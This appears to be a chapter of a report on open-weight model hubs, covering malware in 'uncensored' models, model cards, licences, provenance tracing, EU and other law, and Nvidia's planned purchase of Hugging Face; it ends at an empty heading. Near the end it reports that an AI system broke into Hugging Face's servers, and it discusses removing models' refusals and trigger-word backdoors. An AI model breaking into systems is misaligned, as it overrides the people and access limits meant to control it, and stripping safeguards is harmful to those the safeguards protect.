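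According to the Japanese news site Gigazine, a security researcher named Düzgün scanned more than 3 million Hugging Face repositories in November 2026 and found malware in five models advertised as uncensored. Some of it could steal saved passwords and use the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In two of the models, the malicious code was present from the start but could not run until the uploader changed the files about ten days later. A hub that checks only the first version of a model can therefore miss an attack that a later update activates.

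Five models out of more than 3 million is a tiny share, although the scan counted only the cases it could detect. These cases also show that people who download a stripped model may be putting themselves at risk. They are trusting an uploader who may be anonymous, and they have a reason to choose that copy over the developer's original because it is advertised as not refusing requests.

Malicious code is easier to detect than a harmful ability because it consists of particular instructions in a particular place. A weights file should contain numbers and a description of how to arrange them. There is almost no legitimate reason for it to include instructions to download a program or read saved passwords, so a scanner can look for them without running the model. A model's ability to produce abusive images or plan an attack is spread across millions or billions of numbers, and no known pattern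 in them reliably identifies it.

The amount of work also depends on the ability being tested. An auditor can check whether an app will undress a synthetic person with one picture and one request, and the result is usually obvious. Testing whether a text model can help with a cyber-attack takes many prompts and people who can judge the answers.

| What the hub looks for | How it could check | What could make the check fail |
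|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Scan the files | The uploader hides the code or adds it later |
| An app that undresses people | Run it on a synthetic picture | The owner changes the app after the test |
| A model that imitates a real person | Read its name and description, and look at sample pictures | The uploader uses a coded name or falsely claims consent |
| A text model that can help with attacks | Try many prompts and have experts judge the answers | The testers miss the prompts that work, or misjudge legitimate security research |

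Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when its target is rare. If a hub scans 3 million repositories and the scanner wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones, staff will have about 3,000 false alarms to check. If only five repositories are infected and the scanner finds them all, fewer than 0.2% of its warnings will be correct. Hubs therefore have reason to show users a warning or have a person check before deleting anything. A test for harmful abilities would make mistakes even more often, since reasonable people disagree about what a model should be able to do.

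Hubs also can't test every combination of files. A LoRA that imitates an actress does nothing until a user attaches it to a base model, and the result depends on which one they choose.

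## Studies of model cards, licences and access gates

Since hubs can't test every file, they rely heavily on what uploaders write about their models. A model card can warn the next user about risks, a licence can forbid some uses, and a gate can require people to accept conditions before they download. A link to the parent model shows where a file came from. But all of these are separate from the weights, so anyone who copies the weights to a new page can leave them behind.

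### What model cards say about risk

Hugging Face's template for model cards has a section called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues checked how many developers had filled it in by June 2024. Of 456,545 ungated models that were ready to use, only 2.2% had any such text, while 15.9% reported some evaluation. They did not count placeholders such as "More information needed", which some training programs insert automatically.

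Individuals had published nearly 88% of these models, and the model card template suits individuals poorly because it divides the work among developers, social scientists and managers. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which people found the risk section the longest and hardest part of the card.

The team then looked more closely at 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. (The abstract gives 7,902, apparently by swapping two digits.) Of these unusually transparent models, 7.9% had documented risks. The odds of having documented risks were about 2.5 times as high for models with a reported evaluation, after adjusting for factors such as size, age and popularity. Testing a model may help its developer notice weaknesses, or careful developers may be more likely both to report evaluations and to document risks.

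Of these models, 789 had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Risk documentation was slightly more common among them than in the whole group, at 8.7%, but less common among the higher scorers. The odds of documentation fell by 53.4% with each standard deviation of extra accuracy, which would lower an 8.7% chance to about 4.3%.

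Chakraborti and colleagues describe the high performers as "less accountable", but whether one section of a card contains text is weak evidence for that. Only about 69 of the 789 models had such a section, so a few more or fewer could have changed the estimate noticeably. A less prominent finding, that leaderboard entrants who had published many models were less likely to document risks, is more relevant to repackagers. The sample wasn't chosen to study accounts that convert models by the thousand, but they would be an extreme case of the same pattern.

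The most popular models seem to be much better documented. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had what the researchers call safety-specific fields.

This figure appears to come from a keyword search, which is a much looser test. The keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers include every word that starts with "capabilit", so a card that mentions "reasoning capabilities" would count. The researchers found 256 models whose cards contain keywords from this category, probably far more than discuss weapons.

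The number of safety keywords in a model's card had almost no relationship with its downloads. It varied more by developer, with Meta and Google using many and Qwen few. Users therefore don't seem to favour models with fuller documentation, at least among those that are already popular. The comparison can't show whether sparse documentation keeps a new model from becoming popular.

### Whether a repackager would fill in a safety card

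Chae and colleagues want developers to publish a standard "safety card" with each model. The card would list the models used to create the new one, including any that generated its training data or graded its answers, and describe how the developer trained it to refuse. It would also give test results, such as how often the model refuses direct harmful requests and whether it still refuses when the request is part of a role-play. Anyone who published a modified version would have to update or replace the card, and repeat the tests after a significant change. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word.

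A repackager could easily supply part of this, because the source file and output precision are already available to the software that compresses the model. Testing takes much more work. For the repackager with more than 26,000 models in 10a Labs' survey, running 400 prompts on each would produce over 10 million answers to judge.

The repackager would gain little from documenting the model. Documentation doesn't appear to attract downloads, and an honest warning might lead users to choose a rival's copy with less documentation. People who install a model by typing its name into a program may never see the card.

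Uploaders who remove refusals on purpose might be happy to complete some of the tests, because they advertise low refusal rates, as the uploader of one modified GLM-5.3 model did. A safety card would make those rates easier to compare, but it wouldn't discourage anyone from making such models.

Chae and colleagues leave incentives as an open question. They suggest that hubs could offer badges or better placement to well-documented models, and restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. They also propose tools that would automatically pass on information about a model's origins when someone modifies or republishes it. The last idea seems the most promising for repackagers because it requires almost no work from them. A hub could require the uploader of a compressed file to name its parent, then display the parent's warnings on the new page. The hub should also state whether anyone has tested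 the copy, since quantising can change how often a model refuses.

### Licences that restrict use

A conventional open-source licence lets people use a program for any purpose. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, let people use, modify and share a model but forbid certain uses. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, published one called OpenRAIL-M in 2022. Stable Diffusion came with a similar licence, which restricts uses such as discrimination, exploitation and medical advice. Someone who shares a modified version must pass these restrictions on to its users.

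Licences with use policies fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025, in a sample of leading models that Longpre and colleagues had annotators classify. According to one of the study's captions, such licences were mainly replacing unrestricted ones. The study's table doesn't support this for recent years, since unrestricted licences accounted for 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025.

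Missing licences are a larger problem. Models with no documented licence accounted for 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025. People who download one can't tell from its page whether an earlier developer prohibited their intended use.

Terms can also change as people modify a model, which is sometimes called licence drift. DeepSeek has released small "distilled" models, which it made by training other developers' models on answers from its own large one. According to Chae and colleagues, these models are covered by both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the models DeepSeek started from. Someone who repackages one and copies only the "MIT" label would drop the second set of terms, perhaps unknowingly.

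Some developers attach restrictions that their own licence undermines. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, and neither the licence nor the model cards mention the policy. Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use, because it grants broad rights and lists everything a redistributor must do in return. A repackager who ignores the policy may therefore still be complying with the licence. The same question arises for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy.

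Even a consistent licence is difficult to enforce. It isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights, and US courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely links to without clear notice. The developer also has to detect violations that happen on other people's computers. A licence may have the most effect when a hub uses it as grounds for removing a file, as Hugging Face did with one of the Xi Jinping voice models.

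Chae and colleagues have drafted a version of Apache 2.0 for AI models. It adds a use policy and replaces the copyright notice, which redistributors normally have to keep, with the model card. This would give repackagers a legal reason to preserve the card. But the developer would have to choose the new licence at release, and many might not want to. The Open Source Initiative doesn't approve licences that exclude particular uses, so adopting the new licence would mean giving up the open-source label, which many users value.

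### How many downloads pass through a gate

In Longpre and colleagues' sample, about 96% of downloads in 2025 came from pages that did not require users to accept conditions or share information. Models that required users only to accept conditions accounted for 2.4% of downloads, and models that required both accounted for 1.2%. Longpre and colleagues say that this kind of gating is increasing. That is true compared with all earlier years combined, but the share for models that required only acceptance was higher in 2024, at 3.3%.

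These figures can't show how well gates work, because a download from an ungated copy of a gated model counts as an ordinary ungated download. A compressed copy of the smallest Llama 3.2 model accounted for 1.0% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. Meta gates its Llama models, but Longpre and colleagues don't say whether this copy was gated.

The forum advice to use Unsloth's copy of Llama doesn't show how many other gated models have ungated copies. Someone could measure this by listing every gated model on Hugging Face, following the links to its copies and fine-tunes, and recording which of those can be downloaded without approval. The count would miss copies that don't name the original model.

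Chakraborti and colleagues left gated models out of their study because the files and editing history were private. A developer that adds a gate to limit misuse may also make it harder for outsiders to check how it documents the model.

### How a fine-tune can lose its warnings

Suppose a developer releases a model behind an access gate. The licence forbids using it for medical advice, and the card warns that the model often gets drug doses wrong. A hobbyist with approved access trains it further to plan meals and publishes the result. The new page names the parent model and the licence, but the card discusses only recipes. An automated account then compresses the meal-planning model and uploads it under another name, with a card that lists only file sizes. A company finds this copy and builds it into an app for people with diabetes.

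| Page | Gate | Medical restriction | Warning about doses | Named parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Yes | In the licence | Yes | None needed |
| Meal planner | No | Only if the user looks up the licence | No | Original model |
| Compressed copy | No | No | No | No |

Although nobody in this example meant to hide anything, the company has no easy way to learn that the first developer forbade this use, or why. If that developer later finds a worse fault and searches for models made from its own, it will find the meal planner but not the copy in the app.

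The example is invented, but each kind of gap is common. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found that only 15.6% of 52,227 language models gave information about their training data. One uploader had published a model without a card, and another had published one whose card didn't mention its training data. A third had uploaded what looked like nearly the same model to the site twice under different names.

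About 41% of the changes to weight files in the study didn't show up in the model's name or documentation, so even a user who checks for updates may miss a change. Version numbers were little help, because major and minor versions didn't differ significantly in the kinds of changes they contained. Someone who tested a model and downloaded it again three months later could get a different model with no indication that the old test results might no longer apply.

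### Tracing a model's parents

The simplest way to build a family tree of models is to use what uploaders disclose. Hugging Face has a field for the parent model, and names and cards often give further clues. Ajibode and colleagues used this information to trace their 52,227 models to only 299 base models. Longpre and colleagues, whose annotators also consulted papers and code repositories, cite two larger maps of Hugging Face from 2025, by Laufer and colleagues and by Horwitz and colleagues. Trees built from metadata show which models people build on, but they can't show where the compressed meal planner came from, because its uploader disclosed nothing.

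Comparing models' weights can fill some of these gaps. Developers usually start training with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning generally changes the parent's weights only slightly. If three of the parent's weights are 0.52, −0.31 and 0.18, a fine-tune might have 0.53, −0.30 and 0.16, a total difference of 0.04. An unrelated model with −0.12, 0.44 and 0.07 in the same places would differ by 1.50. When millions of weights match as closely as the fine-tune's match its parent's, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

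Casper and colleagues cite two statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and work by Horwitz and colleagues that reconstructed models' family trees from their weights alone. A hub could use these methods to suggest a parent model when an uploader doesn't name one. But similar weights don't show which model came first, and two fine-tunes of the same parent will also resemble each other. Upload dates would help, but someone may upload an older model after a newer one.

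Comparing two models takes little computation, but comparing every pair among 3 million models would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons. Checking each model against 300 likely base models would take 900 million comparisons, and a hub could skip most of those because the models differ in size or design. The hub would also have to check thousands of new uploads a day.

Casper and colleagues list several unsolved problems in tracing a model's origins. A merge blends the weights of several models, but most current methods look for only one parent, and measuring how much each parent contributed is also unsolved. A distilled model may learn another model's habits from its answers without sharing any of its weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also alter the weights to mislead a comparison.

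A developer can make its model easier to recognise by adding a watermark before release. It might train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. Some other watermarks mark the text as the model generates it, but anyone running the model can switch those off. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for attributing a model's output can become undetectable after the model is quantised, fine-tuned or merged. Open-weight models ordinarily go through these changes, so a watermark that can't survive them is of little use. Some patterns in the weights last longer, but distillation or several changes combined can still remove them.

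A third approach would let developers use cryptographic methods to prove how they trained a model. In principle, a developer could show that it left out certain data, or applied a particular kind of safety training, without revealing the rest of its data. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters is currently far too expensive. Casper and colleagues expect these proofs to be useful for safety only in niche cases, even if the cost falls.

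Casper and colleagues also checked the technical reports for 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of provenance methods. Developers may use such methods without disclosing them, but a watermark doesn't help a hub that doesn't know to look for it.

### The Base Labs partnership

In September 2026, Hugging Face joined Base Labs and Goodfire AI in a partnership on the safety of open-weight models. Base Labs is the research laboratory of Baseten, an inference provider, and Goodfire AI studies the inner workings of models. The partners plan to develop and publish methods for training open-weight models safely and for evaluating and monitoring them, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid.

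A hosting company has a better commercial reason to pay for safety work than a repackager does. Base Labs' *Our research agenda* says that many organisations hesitate to use open models because they don't trust them. It promises a "safety stack" for problems such as censorship and trigger words that change a model's behaviour when they appear in a prompt. If this reassures customers, Baseten can presumably sell more hosting.

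The agenda also proposes moulding models to values "more aligned with American open-source". As with Nous Research's retraining of Qwen, an intermediary would choose a model's values as well as repair its safeguards. Customers who want protection from hidden triggers may not want the new values, so it would help if Base Labs released and tested the two changes separately.

In *A note from the lab*, Base Labs promises to publish all its results, including negative ones. Negative results could be especially useful for safeguards, because a method that works on the original model may fail once someone compresses or fine-tunes the model, and repackagers would need to know. According to TecnoAndroid, the monitoring continues after release, when modified versions begin to circulate. The partners will need to recognise those versions even when their pages don't name the model they were derived from.

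## What the law asks of hubs and of people who modify models

Uploaders mostly decide for themselves whether to name the model they modified, copy its warnings or test the result. European law makes some of this documentation compulsory, but mainly for companies that train large models, and few people who modify a model have to meet the same requirements. Hubs have duties about how they handle complaints, but very few about what the models they host can do. The main exception is the EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which applies to hubs only indirectly.

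### Who counts as a model's provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and first offers it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission enforces these duties, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

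The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that many operations, so most well-known language models are far above the threshold.

When a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the European Commission regards the developer as the provider. OpenAI therefore took on the provider's duties when it uploaded gpt-oss to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

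Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't need the representative or the two kinds of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and basic information about how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. This requirement gives them a legal reason to fill in a part of the model card that most uploaders leave empty.

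The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Below that level, none of the provider's duties requires a model to refuse anything, so a developer could release an open-weight model with no refusal training and still comply.

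The Commission's definition of an open licence also affects gates and use restrictions. A licence does not qualify as open if it allows only research, or if it requires companies with very many users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done. The guidelines are less clear on safety restrictions. One passage allows hardly any limits on use, while a later one lets developers prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A responsible AI licence might qualify under the later passage, but its author would have to show that each restriction is proportionate.

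Developers can verify users' identities without losing the exemption, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country. But if they collect personal data for anything other than security, the Commission treats this like charging for the model. A developer that used the contact details from its access gate for marketing would therefore lose the exemption.

### The one-third test for modified models

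Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original model took to train, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the threshold for the relevant class of model. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. These are the strictest cutoffs that could apply, because every model above a threshold took at least the threshold amount of computing to train.

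Nous Research's retraining of Qwen shows how high even the stricter line is. The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter needs about two operations to process a token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Nous trained a model with 27 billion parameters on 52.8 million tokens:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (52.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The fallback line is nearly 4,000 times higher.

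| Change to a model with 27 billion parameters | Training operations | Share of the fallback line |
|---|---|---|
| Quantising it without further training | 0 | 0% |
| Nous's retraining, with one pass over the text | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.03% |
| The same with two passes, as one news report described | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05% |
| Training on about 206 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10²² | 100% |

The fallback probably wouldn't apply to Nous, because Nous could estimate how much compute Alibaba used. If Alibaba had trained the original model on 30 trillion tokens, a hypothetical but plausible number, it would have used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is about 190,000 times what Nous needed for one pass.

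Nous also used another company's model as a teacher. For the largest models, the Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public. Counting it here would barely change the result. A teacher with a trillion parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, would have needed about 10²⁰ operations to generate the whole text, or 0.3% of the fallback line.

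A company can therefore change a widely used model's political values without becoming its provider under this test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is deliberately high so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without much regulation. The Commission admits in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

Most modifiers who cross the threshold wouldn't have to preserve safeguards either. Their duties cover only what they changed, such as the new training data. If they release the result under an open licence, they need only the copyright policy and the data summary, not the technical documentation. Those who cross the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model have much heavier duties, because the Commission presumes that the new version also has systemic risk.

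### Whether removing refusals should count

Although computing power is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, it is a poor measure of safety. Abliteration, for example, removes a model's refusals with little or no training, so it adds almost nothing to the total that the compute test measures. But removing the refusals of a very capable model might well meet the broader test of whether a change significantly affects systemic risk.

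The guidelines leave room for this argument because they call the one-third test "indicative" and require case-by-case assessment. The FAQ leaves much less room, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. A hobbyist who relied on the FAQ would have good reason to feel misled if the Commission pursued them under the broader test. But if the Commission never uses that test, people who deliberately remove safeguards from the most capable open models will escape the Act's main safety duties.

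Some of the responsibility may fall on the original developer instead. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as fine-tuning to remove refusals. Tests like OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it would help a developer meet this expectation.

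Merging two models takes little computing, but the guidelines count the training behind both sets of weights when estimating the merged model's total compute. If that training also counted as part of the modification, a hobbyist could cross the threshold in a few minutes on an ordinary computer. The Commission probably didn't intend this and should say so.

### Notices, reasons and appeals

Hubs have more duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers companies that store and publish what their users upload. Its heaviest requirements, including yearly risk assessments and outside audits, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11–12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably much smaller. Hugging Face had 13 million users worldwide in 2025, which also suggests it is below the threshold, although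 the DSA also counts visitors without accounts.

Smaller hubs must still let people report illegal content, and must tell them what the hub decided. When a hub restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the site's rules, it must give the uploader a specific reason. This applies to demotion as well as deletion, so Hugging Face must tell the owner why if it "unranks" a model. If the user audnai is in the EU, Hugging Face had to give them a reason for taking down the modified GLM-5.3 in October.

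Platforms bigger than a small business must also offer a free appeal that isn't decided by software alone, and deal with certified bodies that settle disputes out of court. They must send their decisions and the reasons for them, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. If those records were complete, researchers could use them to count a hub's removals, which they can't do from Hugging Face's own log.

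The DSA also requires hubs to apply their terms proportionately. If a hub removes someone's model, that person could point to nearly identical models the hub has left online, although the hub may have good reasons to deal first with models that people have reported.

These duties make a hub's decisions easier to challenge, but they don't specify which safeguards a model should have. They mostly help uploaders who object to a removal and people who report something illegal. They offer much less support to someone who reports a lawful model because it helps with cyber-attacks.

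### Whether a model can be illegal content

Under the DSA, content is illegal if it breaks EU or national law, either by itself or through an activity it relates to. Model weights are information, so they can be illegal content. The easiest case is a model that has memorised illegal material and readily reproduces it. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed file, since the law treats a compressed file like the original if everyone knows how to open it.

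A model that is merely able to produce illegal content is much harder to classify. Almost any capable image model could produce a defamatory picture, and almost any language model could write a threat. If that ability made the model file illegal, hubs would have to remove most of what they host. There is also no general rule for when a model that has learned an artist's style or a fictional character infringes copyright. EU data protection law may apply when a model assembles information about a person, even if all of it was already public and some of it is wrong.

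A hub isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it does. A report counts as giving it that knowledge only if a careful host could tell that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A moderator can often judge a picture by looking at it, but to judge a model they may need to know which base model to attach it to, what prompt to use and whether the person in the result consented. Gorwa and Veale's proposed evidence pack would let a complainant supply these details in a form that left the hub little excuse for waiting.

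EU countries can't require a hub to monitor everything its users upload. Hubs may still test models voluntarily, and under the DSA they don't lose their immunity just because they do so.

### The ban on undressing tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act in July 2026. One covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

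The provider of a system breaks the ban if it intended the system to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Lawmakers listed possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse.

AI Forensics' tests on Hugging Face closely fit the second case, because most of the leading image-editing models undressed a synthetic woman on request and few apps had a filter. The owner of an app without a filter could hardly claim that this result was unforeseeable. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems wouldn't help the owner, because it doesn't cover prohibited practices.

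The law makes some allowance for open releases. Providers only have to anticipate ways around their safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". Rewording a prompt clearly isn't such a modification, but fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals probably is. When someone reports a way around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. A company running a website can change its filter the same day, but a developer who has published weights can only release a better version.

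This seems a sensible compromise. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group on the social effects of AI, argued in April that open-source AI can include safeguards like those in ChatGPT, but that absolute certainty is virtually impossible. A law that demanded certainty would ban nearly every open image model, while exempting open models would protect few of the people in the photographs that AI Forensics' decoy apps received.

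### Where the ban may miss

The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes a system from a model, which is usually one of its parts. An image-editing Space, with its upload box and button, is plainly a system. A LoRA that imitates an actress is harder to classify because it does nothing by itself. A regulator could argue that a person who publishes it with instructions and a compatible pornographic model is effectively supplying a system. The uploader could answer that lawmakers deliberately limited the ban to systems.

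Many uploaders may also fall outside the ban because the Act covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. That includes free products, but it may not include files that a hobbyist shares without earning anything from them. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties under the Act either, so criminal law would have to deal with someone who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image.

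The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But regulators may struggle to find an anonymous uploader in another country and collect a fine.

A hub isn't normally the provider of an app that a user has published on its site, but the ban can still lead to removals. It makes offering some apps unlawful, so a victim can report one as illegal content, and the hub then risks liability if it does nothing. Regulators can also order online services to take products down, under a separate EU regulation on market surveillance. Hugging Face could easily carry out such an order for an app on its own servers.

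The ban applies directly to a company that runs an undressing app under its own name. It could also apply directly to an inference provider or hub that builds its own image editor. Since these companies see each request, regulators can reasonably expect more of them than of someone who has only published weights.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission used its powers under the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps, The Brussels Times reported. The newspaper named no model hub among the recipients. Starting with large app stores makes sense if the aim is to reach casual users quickly, but it postpones scrutiny of the sites where app makers may get their models.

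Enforcement has started slowly. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a summary of a Politico report, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators they need to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wanted the authorities to look at the whole distribution chain, including platforms and payment services. Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies, which suggests that this approach could work.

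The Commission is accepting comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban. The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty by stating whether an add-on file counts as a system and what a hub should do after receiving a credible report about such a file.

### Do hubs still fall through the gap?

In 2024, Gorwa and Veale argued that model hubs operated in "a sort of regulatory vacuum". They thought platform law focused on very large social media sites, while the AI Act treated hubs as neither developers nor users of AI. A hub might count as a "distributor" under the Act, but this would conflict with the rules that protect hosts from liability for what their users upload.

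The European Commission has confirmed that, under the AI Act, a developer who uploads a model to a hub is the model's provider, and the hub is not. Calling hubs distributors wouldn't change much, because a distributor's duties under the Act concern high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and most models on a hub aren't in that category.

Gorwa and Veale want hubs to handle complaints properly, give uploaders due process and be transparent. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires a good deal of this from a medium-sized hub, so their account of it is too pessimistic. They describe its main provisions as applying only to very large platforms, and mention the others in a footnote. However, the DSA has no standard for deciding whether a model is acceptable.

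| File on a hub | Who has duties for it under the AI Act | What could oblige the hub to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's new general-purpose model | The developer | An order from the Commission or another regulator |
| A quantised copy | The developer for the original; usually nobody for the changes | Very little, unless the original is illegal |
| A text model with its refusals removed | Usually nobody for the removal | Very little, unless it contains illegal material |
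| An app that undresses people | The app's owner, if the activity is commercial | A report of illegal content, or a regulator's order |
| An add-on that imitates a real person | Unclear, because it isn't a complete system | A report, if the file breaks national law |

The gap has therefore narrowed mainly for sexual images. It is still about as wide as it was in 2024 for the models stripped of their refusals and the compressed copies that make up much of Hugging Face's catalogue. The law requires almost nobody between a model's original developer and its users to check whether a change has weakened the model's safeguards.

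Ollama's position differs slightly from Hugging Face's. The DSA protects companies that store what other people provide, so Ollama could rely on it for models that users upload to its registry. It has a weaker claim to that protection for entries that its own staff choose, package and publish.

The Commission can also order a provider to recall a general-purpose model from the market, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall of an open-weight model would depend on hubs, registries and hosts removing their copies, although most of these services have no duties as providers.

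### Host immunity in the United States

American law gives hubs stronger protection and fewer procedural duties. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property, so hubs still answer copyright complaints. A hub that stores a user's weights has a good claim to this immunity. An inference provider's claim is weaker because its own servers generate the answer. Fine-tuners can't claim that someone else provided their changes.

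The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, sites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law covers images but not the models that generate them, so a woman could make Civitai remove an intimate sample image of herself while the model file that produced it stayed online.

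California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. This excludes hubs that only store models and almost everyone who fine-tunes or quantises them.

### Britain and China

British criminal law comes closer to treating a model as the material it can produce. According to Gorwa and Veale, the law on indecent images of children covers computer-generated "pseudo-photographs" and any data that someone can convert into one. They think a generative model would sometimes meet this definition. They also point to a terrorism offence that covers information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack. Read literally, this offence could apply to many language models, so it is a poor guide to what a hub should remove.

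In 2025 the British government proposed a more precise offence in its Crime and Policing Bill. It covers people who make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images. This focus on the tool's purpose matters for hubs because the offence would cover a LoRA trained to produce such images, but not an ordinary image model that a criminal could misuse.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, put most of the responsibility on whoever offers a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If the service produces illegal content, its operator must stop it, improve the model and report the matter to the authorities. An inference provider therefore has clear duties even if another company trained the model. Someone who only publishes weights has a better argument that these rules don't apply to them. A hub such as ModelScope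 could be in either position, depending on whether it runs a model for visitors or just stores the file. But Chinese internet law separately requires site operators to stop the spread of forbidden material that users post.

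## The planned sale of Hugging Face and the intrusion of July 2026

The law lets hubs decide what to do about most of the models they host, so it matters who owns the hubs. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest hub, for $12.93 billion. Seven weeks earlier, Hugging Face had disclosed that an AI system had broken into its servers. Both events show how much other people depend on one company's decisions. The break-in also left Hugging Face dependent on safeguards that other companies had set.

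### What Nvidia is buying

Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). But the next year its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia. He had concluded that open-source AI needed more resources than Hugging Face could generate alone, according to *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026), a blog post by the AI software company Artificial Studio.

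Hugging Face is selling for about 86 times its annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* reports that shareholders will get about $11.9 billion and that Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion in share awards to keep the staff. At that price, Nvidia is presumably paying more for the hub's position than for its present business.

Fortune also mentions that Stripe, a payments company, recently bought another distributor, the aggregator OpenRouter, for more than $7 billion. Payment companies had already pushed Civitai, a distributor they didn't own, into changing its rules.

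The sale would also bring Nvidia the core developers of llama.cpp, who joined Hugging Face in February. Georgi Gerganov released the program in March 2023 with the goal of running a 4-bit model on a MacBook (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). His team also created GGUF, the file format that Unsloth and many other repackagers use. Nvidia would therefore employ the people who made it practical to run language models at home without Nvidia's chips. They may well carry on as before, but Nvidia would decide how much time they spend supporting other companies' hardware.

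### What the promises cover

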